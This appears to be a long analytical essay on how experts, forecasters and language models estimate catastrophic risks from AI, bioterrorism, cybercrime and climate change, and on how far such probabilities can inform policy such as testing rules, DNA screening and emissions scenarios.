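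Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was a large improvement but still didn't beat extending the trend, which can't be done for extinction because there is no trend.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then stated each risk as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

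In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The first would justify an enormous public programme, while the second would justify very little public effort.

titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just met. Reading about lightning makes people think of very small probabilities. But percentages can mislead as well, because people mostly use them for things that happen fairly often, and hardly anyone says "0.00001%" in conversation. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and the experiment can't show which.

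It also can't show how much the format would affect experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on people who had already formed a view or were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still change a decision. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 100, it would become 0.03%, far below the minister's threshold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in an interview that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

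### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a government could justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI to someone who doubted it. An insurer can justify the price of a car policy with a reference class, a set of similar drivers whose crashes it has counted. They argue that extinction from AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

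Even plentiful data may not help if they concern much smaller events. titotal describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the death of all humans gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't believe this figure, because it extends the pattern across seven orders of magnitude with no observations. A slight change in the pattern over that range would change the estimate a thousandfold.

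Defenders of forecasting reply that people make useful predictions about events with few close precedents. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still dismissing the idea. This is a good defence of forecasting in general, but it gives less support to an estimate of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, because the forecasters could watch Russian troops gather at the border and only had to look a few months ahead.

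A theory can sometimes support an estimate when there are no precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers can infer how often large ones strike from thousands of small impacts and can calculate the energy released. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates give no information about whether people could control such an AI.

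Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. This shows people which step they disagree about, but the product can be badly wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. If surviving the first stage had made him 90% likely to survive each later one, his chance would have been about 30%. The steps to an AI catastrophe could be linked in the same way, because a company that releases a system it can't control may well be operating under a government that can't respond.

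The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scores can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better.

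This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events less likely than 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Larger exaggerations would show up with fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen, and if the estimates are accurate, there is only a 5% chance that none will. An institute could therefore find out who exaggerates everyday rare risks by writing several hundred questions about them, but it still couldn't show that the skill extends to human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land this year, nobody would prepare for them. This part of their argument seems right.

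They also list pressures that might inflate the estimates. For example, people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Another pressure, from scoring rules, is less of a problem than they suggest. Some rules impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens. They expect this penalty to make an unsure forecaster choose a figure near the top of their range. But the best strategy under such a rule is to report the average, as they explain in a footnote. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% should report about 1%. A minister deciding whether to act also needs this average, even if it is far above the forecaster's lower guess.

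Narayanan and Kapoor's underlying political principle is that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, only those who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimate of the risk. One can accept this as a rule about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. The essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would be adequate if the risk were high. The objection has some force. The minister's rule on outside testing is worth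 its cost of 1 unit whenever the risk is above 2%, but it would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless it brought other benefits. A minister who rejected it for failing that test would be acting, without saying so, as if the risk were below 2%.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that every decision to hurry or regulate a technology relies on a guess about the future. Karger wants these guesses written down so that people can argue about them, and compares the tournament with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison makes the tournament seem more reliable than it is, because economists find out every year whether their forecasts were right.

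These replies justify publishing the estimates but don't make them accurate. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people don't consider extinction from AI negligible. That is enough to justify a precaution that would be worth taking at a risk of 0.1%, although someone who trusts the lowest estimates could still object. It isn't enough to settle the minister's choice between testing, licensing and a ban, which depended on whether the risk was closer to 5%, 30% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to warn against measures as drastic as stopping AI development when a survey is the only support for them. Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but noting that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

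### Forecasts of smaller and nearer events

Conditional estimates can be open to the same criticism. Estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone if somebody builds superintelligence by 2035 relies on no more precedents and no better theory than estimating the unconditional chance. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one of the two conditions comes true. If a parliament passes a law, for example, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without it.

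*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the institute's plan to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe both outcomes and compare the decision's actual effect with the forecast. It will be harder to show that forecasters who succeed in the game can also predict the effects of real laws.

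Conditional forecasts have the advantage that people can check them when they concern something that will soon happen on a small scale. The forecasters in the Active Site trial, for example, learned within months that most of them had overestimated the beginners. Nobody will be able to check their estimates of a major outbreak in the same way.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to forecast large and small losses together. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses four leading AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO publishes the median of the four. The launch forecasts for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity were as follows.

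| Period | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When each model's forecast was conditional on AI improving faster over the next six months than that model had predicted, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

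The smaller losses are the more promising part of the project. They start at a thousand lives or a billion pounds, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Harford, an economist, is sceptical about trading p(doom) figures but notes that people can observe smaller losses, which may reveal something about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the institute's panel of human experts also forecasts a smaller AI disaster alongside the large ones. Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting produced the term "superforecaster", is among the people involved in the project.

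Forecasts of small losses separate good forecasters from bad much more quickly than forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 5%. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the first by only 1.05 to 1, because the second already gave that outcome a 95% chance. Suppose the first also gives a 20% chance that AI will cause a loss of over $1 billion by 2030, and the second gives 80%. Either outcome would favour one of them by four to one, and a few dozen such questions would show fairly clearly which forecaster is better.

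Accurate forecasts of small losses would make a forecaster worth consulting on the near future of AI, but they wouldn't confirm the 6% estimate, because small losses and extinction could have different causes. AI could cause a billion-dollar loss through fraud or a software failure, whereas most extinction scenarios involve systems that resist human control. A few costly accidents could even reduce the risk of a catastrophe if they led governments to act.

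According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO's designers put some trust in the models because the best of them matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July 2026. That test uses ordinary questions. Alexander reports that about a year ago the institute found that AI models did much worse on conditional ones, and that the experts he spoke to expected only gradual improvement. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but it solved one.

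### Agreement among language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the best-known question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time.

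The narrow range of the models' 241 answers shows that the models resemble one another, but does not indicate how close 10% is to the truth. The models did not reach their answers independently. Developers train them on much the same text, including the 2023 survey and years of argument about p(doom), and then shape their answers with similar methods. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources. Averaging many answers removes errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that the models all learned from the same sources.

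In two of Kauk's findings, the models don't seem to be simply copying published estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to ability. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but raised the upper end of their range. These findings could mean that more capable models understand the danger better, or equally that they have absorbed more of the worried literature. Kauk doesn't claim to know which is right. He suggests training models without the published estimates and seeing whether they still arrive at 10%.

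The study is more useful as a record of what people will hear when they ask a chatbot about the risk. They will probably get an answer near 10%, twice the researchers' median, with no indication of how much the researchers disagreed. Some of those people will later answer surveys, and their answers may end up in the text that trains new models, so agreement could grow for years even if nobody learns anything more about the risk.

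Kauk asked only for probabilities between 0 and 1, in a single English prompt. Somebody could easily repeat the study by showing the models the example about lightning and asking for "1 in X". If the models' answers fell as far as the college graduates' did, the agreement on 10% would be due more to the form of the question than to anything the models had learned about AI.

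## AI risk estimates that name a scenario or a safeguard

Each language model in Kauk's study gave one unconditional figure. Several studies since 2025 have instead attached conditions to the question, some of which come close to describing actions a government or company could take.

### Faster or slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were as follows.

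| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

Nobody can simply choose one of these futures, so the 8-point gap isn't the effect of any action. A government could, however, pass a law that makes rapid progress less likely, such as a limit on the computing power that companies use to train AI. To get from the scenarios to the law, someone has to estimate how far the law would change the chance of rapid progress. If that chance is q₀ without the law and q₁ with it, and we pretend that these are the only two futures, then

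delta = (q₀ − q₁) × (risk with rapid progress − risk with slow progress).

A law that lowered the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 30% would reduce the risk by 2100 by a tenth of 8 points, or 0.8 points. If a catastrophe costs 100 units, as in the earlier examples, the law is worth having only if it costs less than 0.8 units. The 8 points come from the panel's answers, but those answers don't show how much a law would lower the chance of rapid progress.

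Even the chance of rapid progress is hard to get from the panel's answers. In an earlier wave, the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, then changed its wording after a critic objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The critic was right, because the same answer can reflect different beliefs. One expert might answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and the rest will choose something slower, which means they think rapid progress is very unlikely. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it.

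The formula also assumes that the law works only by changing the pace. A rule on outside testing might make rapid progress less dangerous without changing the pace. If rapid progress had a 40% chance and the rule cut its risk from 10% to 8%, the rule would also reduce overall risk by 0.8 points, but LEAP's question can't measure that effect. Rapid progress could also be a sign of weak regulation, so speed may not explain all of the 8-point gap.

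The value of a law that only delays progress is even harder to estimate. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the last row of the table runs to 2100. If a law postponed the rapid scenario by five years, AI progress would look slow in 2030, but most of the danger might still arrive later. The slow column includes many futures in which AI stays weak for decades, so it probably understates the risk that would remain after a short delay.

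The 10% also reflects some safeguards that forecasters expected. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The institute could estimate a law's effect much better by asking for the risk under rapid progress both with a named law and without it.

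The answers are more directly useful for comparing dangers. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. A foundation that funds work on both AI and pandemics therefore has some reason to watch which scenario is unfolding, although AI's share of the risk doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce.

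### A package of unnamed safeguards

An estimate is a step closer to guiding action when it assumes a scenario in which people respond to the danger. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland presented such a scenario to 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

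The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

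Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious damage to things such as democracy and privacy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm. They may have been no more worried than LEAP's experts, whose definition of catastrophe required more than 800 million deaths. The next table gives the mean chance of catastrophic harm for five of the leading risks.

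| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Environmental harm (12%) and unemployment and inequality (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

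The rows can't simply be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped somebody build a biological weapon, for example, could belong in either of the first two rows. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one happened. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

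The same people answered for both scenarios, so subtracting one column from the other is valid, but the result is hard to use. Suppose the minister has to vote on the outside testing bill. The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to remove about 10 points of the risk from dangerous capabilities, but nobody told them whether those mitigations included outside testing. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, because naming a level of spending might have anchored the experts to a number that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

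The experts' written comments give an idea of the range of measures they considered. One, writing about discrimination, had in mind audits for bias, more varied training data and human oversight. Another, writing about toxic content, expected better filters, labels on AI-made media and pressure from advertisers. A third, writing about AI with its own goals, thought current approaches would reduce the risk only slightly. The minister could not learn from any of these comments what outside testing might do about a biological weapon.

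The word "cost-effective" is also a problem. The minister wants to know whether a measure reduces the risk enough to justify its cost, but the scenario assumes that it does. An expert who considered most AI regulation a waste of money could still have estimated a large reduction in risk by imagining only the few rules that worked.

The table gives an official limited help in choosing which risk to tackle first. Absolute reductions were largest for the risks that started highest, and Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell whether those risks are easier to reduce or had more room to fall. The last column partly corrects for this by showing each reduction as a percentage of the starting risk. Experts seem most hopeful about unsafe competition, where mitigations removed 58% of the estimated risk, and less hopeful about concentrated power. But the official still couldn't convert these percentages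 into a benefit, because a "catastrophe" might be a $100 billion loss or permanent authoritarian rule. The researchers concede that such rule could be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The study supports the modest claim that experts who know these risks think sensible measures could reduce them, in some cases by around half. That is a reason to look for such measures. Saeri and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, but they did not ask which measures work or what they cost, and they suggest a separate study to find out.

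### Two safeguards against epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) named their safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%.

The forecasters then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed two safeguards: AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules), and the law would require firms that make DNA to order to screen their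 customers and orders.

Taken at face value, this comparison means the safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. An epidemic in this study kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.0085 × 100,000).

That is a minimum, and probably far too low. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) puts the average toll of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at about 2.5 million deaths, based largely on the record of natural epidemics. At that toll, the same 0.85 points would amount to about 21,000 lives a year. The average depends heavily on the weight given to very rare, very large epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million lowers the range to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

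Of the surveys, this study comes closest to a usable estimate of how much safeguards change the risk. It holds AI's abilities fixed while adding the safeguards, so experts have less reason to treat the safeguards as a sign that the world has become more dangerous. There are still several obstacles to using the 0.85-point difference in a decision.

One is purely statistical. The 1.25% and the 0.4% are both medians, and subtracting one from the other can give a very different result from taking the median of each person's difference. An example with three invented experts shows this.

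| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.35% | 0.05 |
| B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| C | 3% | 0.4% | 2.6 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.05 |

The medians fall by 0.85 points, just as in the real study, although two of the three experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. The difference between the mean risks always equals the mean reduction, which is 0.9 points here, but nearly all of that reduction comes from expert C. A government would want to see each expert's reduction before spending money based on the 0.85-point fall.

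The 0.4% estimate also assumes both safeguards are in place, so it isn't enough to decide whether to add either one. Suppose DNA screening alone would bring the risk down to 0.5%. If the screening law was already in force, an AI company that strengthened its models' defences would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Without the law, the same step might lower it much more, so the company needs an estimate that reflects whether the law is in force.

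The first safeguard combines two measures: in the institute's fuller description, frontier models had to be protected against jailbreaks and also proprietary, meaning that nobody outside the company could download them. The short statement of the finding mentions only the protection against jailbreaks. A ban on releasing the most advanced models for download would be far more controversial than a better filter, and a minister who read only the short version could adopt the filter and expect the benefit of both measures.

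The estimate of 850 lives saved a year also assumes that half of non-experts can make influenza. In the Active Site trial of mid-2025, only about 5% of beginners with AI completed easier tasks. If the assumed scenario had a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, it would contribute 85 lives to the expected yearly benefit. The full expected benefit would also include the safeguards' effect in all other scenarios.

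People's beliefs may change less than they predict. In the same study, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in lab experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. Yet the median forecast that Parry and colleagues later collected for the Active Site trial was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader class of outbreaks. The two groups of forecasters differed, and the later one may not have had the test result in mind. But forecasters can also agree that a hypothetical result would be alarming, then find reasons to discount it when it happens.

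The estimate for widespread ability has changed less. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what the risk would be if half the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core laboratory tasks. The median answer was 1.3%, almost the same as the earlier 1.25%. Forecasters seem to give more weight to practical success in a laboratory than to a high score on a written test.

### Building the estimate from parts

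Righetti tried to split the overall effect into parts that could be estimated separately. The model starts with the number of people in three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, other science graduates, and everyone else with some relevant education or resources. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

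Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them produce a satisfactory plan of attack. A laboratory trial and a panel of judges could test these two conditions. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to do the technical work rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most newly capable people are much less likely to try than the most motivated biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

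These figures assume no new safeguards, so AI companies could prevent at most the extra 12,000 deaths by blocking this kind of help. Preventing all of them would be worth roughly $100 billion a year, using US disaster planners' value of about $8.75 million per life. A company could spend a great deal on filters before the cost exceeded that amount, although the range around the estimate of 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model estimated a smaller rise, from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. They had read Righetti's estimates first, which may have pulled their answers closer to those figures.

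An estimate's separate parts show where a safeguard would matter. When Righetti raised only the science graduates' success rate in the laboratory, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising the rate at which graduates attempted an attack to one in a million as well pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A filter that kept AI from teaching laboratory skills would therefore prevent more expected deaths if AI also made such attacks more appealing.

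### From a test score to ransomware losses

Cybercrime offers much more data than bioterrorism. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of AI-assisted attacks for the research organisation SaferAI. They criticise AI companies for mostly checking whether an AI model has reached a dangerous level of ability and then adding safeguards, without measuring how much risk the safeguards remove. Their risk models are meant to link an AI model's test scores to losses in dollars.

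One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small firms. A fairly skilled criminal group breaks in through a firm's internet-facing software, copies and encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock them and to keep them private. The yearly loss depends on the number of such groups, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

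The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker actions such as gaining access or moving through a network. They treat an attack as successful only if every step works, so they multiply the chances of the steps. They first estimate all the numbers for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert advice.

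The researchers test AI with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They rank the tasks by difficulty and take the hardest one an AI can solve as a measure of its overall ability. Experts then estimate a range for each factor, assuming criminals have an AI of that ability. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses, which can be compared with the losses in the world without AI.

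In one invented draw, an attack has three steps, and attackers without AI have a 40% chance of breaking in, a 50% chance of moving through the network and a 50% chance of encrypting the files. Multiplying these chances gives the attack a 10% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 60%, the attack's chance of success rises to 15%. The last column of the table includes a safeguard, such as faster repair of software flaws, that brings the chance of breaking in back to 40%.

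| Factor | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks per group each year | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $135 million | $90 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than triples. The safeguard lowers that total by $45 million a year, so a government should be willing to pay up to that amount for it. It cancels AI's help with breaking in but removes less than half of the $95 million that AI added, because there are still more groups making more attacks and doing more damage.

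In seven of the nine real models, the best AI of the time increased the expected loss, and AI that could solve every task on the tests increased it considerably more. No single factor explained the increases across all the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the models, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the rest. In the one model where both made estimates, the language models' estimates were similar to the human experts' for chances of success, but often much lower for increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a disagreement about any one of them changes the total by the same proportion.

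The tests also make the estimates less reliable. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which many attacks need, so the researchers had to assume that hacking ability was some guide to it. Once an AI solves every task in a test, further improvement no longer raises its score or the risk model's estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved about 60% of Cybench in 2025. The risk models also assume that criminals can make full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a downloadable model. To measure the value of its own safeguards, an AI company would have to replace that assumption with an estimate of how often they hold.

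Modellers can compare their estimates with actual losses every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The actual total will show whether the forecasts were roughly right, but two models could produce the same total from different assumptions about whether AI mostly helps criminals to break in or to attack more firms. Faster software repairs look like a good investment only if AI mostly helps criminals to break in, so a regulator choosing between safeguards would learn more from records of how each attack began.

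## Scenarios and worst cases in climate and pandemic policy

In the AI surveys, researchers ask experts for probabilities of disasters that depend partly on what governments decide to do. Climate scientists have been more reluctant to give such probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It called them all equally valid and gave none a probability.

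### The dispute of 2001

The panel's 2001 assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The top of the previous range was 3.5°C, so readers wanted to know how seriously to take the new upper end.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, thought the IPCC should give decision-makers probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side's argument that decision-makers who get no probabilities from experts will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. In another chapter of the same assessment, the IPCC (2007) records that Schneider and the economist John Reilly expected users to pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely.

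The estimated chance of more than 3.5°C of warming depended heavily on the method. Treating every temperature in the range as equally likely gives a 52% chance. Using a bell-shaped curve with the 90% limits from Reilly and colleagues, 1.1 and 4.5°C, gives about 25%.

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped create the scenarios, disagreed with Schneider. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they replied that researchers need to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Their side of the debate held that experts dispute even the models they would use to calculate such probabilities, so a precise figure would overstate what anyone knows.

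Each side was right about a different user. A finance minister setting a carbon tax for a large economy needs to know how much warming to expect with and without the tax. The minister doesn't need the probability of high emissions, because the tax helps determine it. An engineer designing a sea wall can't influence the world's emissions, so she needs to know how likely high emissions are. Suppose an extra half-metre of wall costs £3 million and prevents £40 million of damage, but only if emissions are high. The extra height is worth paying for if the probability of high emissions is above 7.5%, so the engineer can't decide from a set of scenarios without probabilities.

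Climate scientists do give probabilities for the part that physics determines, which is how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the newest set of seven scenarios through a simple climate model and got these results for five of them.

| Scenario | What governments do | Warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
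| High | Roll back current policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Medium-to-low | Wait until 2040, then cut to net zero by 2100 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Low | Aim to stay likely below 2°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Very low | Keep as close to 1.5°C as plausible | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

A government can subtract one scenario's warming estimate from another's without knowing how likely either scenario is. Acting from 2040 instead of keeping today's policies lowers the central estimate by 0.6°C. This difference is approximate because different modelling teams produced the two scenarios. Comparing the high scenario with the medium one is less reliable, since the high scenario also assumes a more divided world with a different population and economy.

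### How a high scenario became a forecast

Schneider's warning came true with a later scenario, RCP8.5. It was the highest of four pathways that modellers produced around 2011 for use in climate models, each named after the extra heat it would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, writes that the developers of RCP8.5 chose it to represent the top tenth of published scenarios without climate policy. They stated that they attached no likelihood to any of the four pathways.

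Keywan Riahi, who led the work on RCP8.5, described it in a paper as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning the high end of what might happen without climate policy. Hundreds of later papers dropped "high-emission" and called it business as usual. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to study a future without it had no other pathway to use. They also had a good technical reason to use RCP8.5, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Riahi told Hausfather he wished the original wording had been clearer.

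Some probabilities were available by 2019. In one exercise, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance, assuming no climate policy. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by the end of the century. The engineer with the 7.5% threshold would build the higher wall using the study's figure and the lower one using the experts' figure, even before allowing for the chance that governments would act. This sevenfold disagreement supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's doubts. But an engineer who saw both figures would still have been better off than one who read "business as usual" and assumed that high emissions were the most likely outcome.

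Correcting the mistake also drew criticism. In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming. The climatologist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020) that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument.

In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. A month later, President Donald Trump said the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out that the IPCC neither develops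 nor owns the scenarios and had published no such admission. The US government then proposed removing the highest scenarios from its National Climate Assessment. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) calls this proposal a serious mistake.

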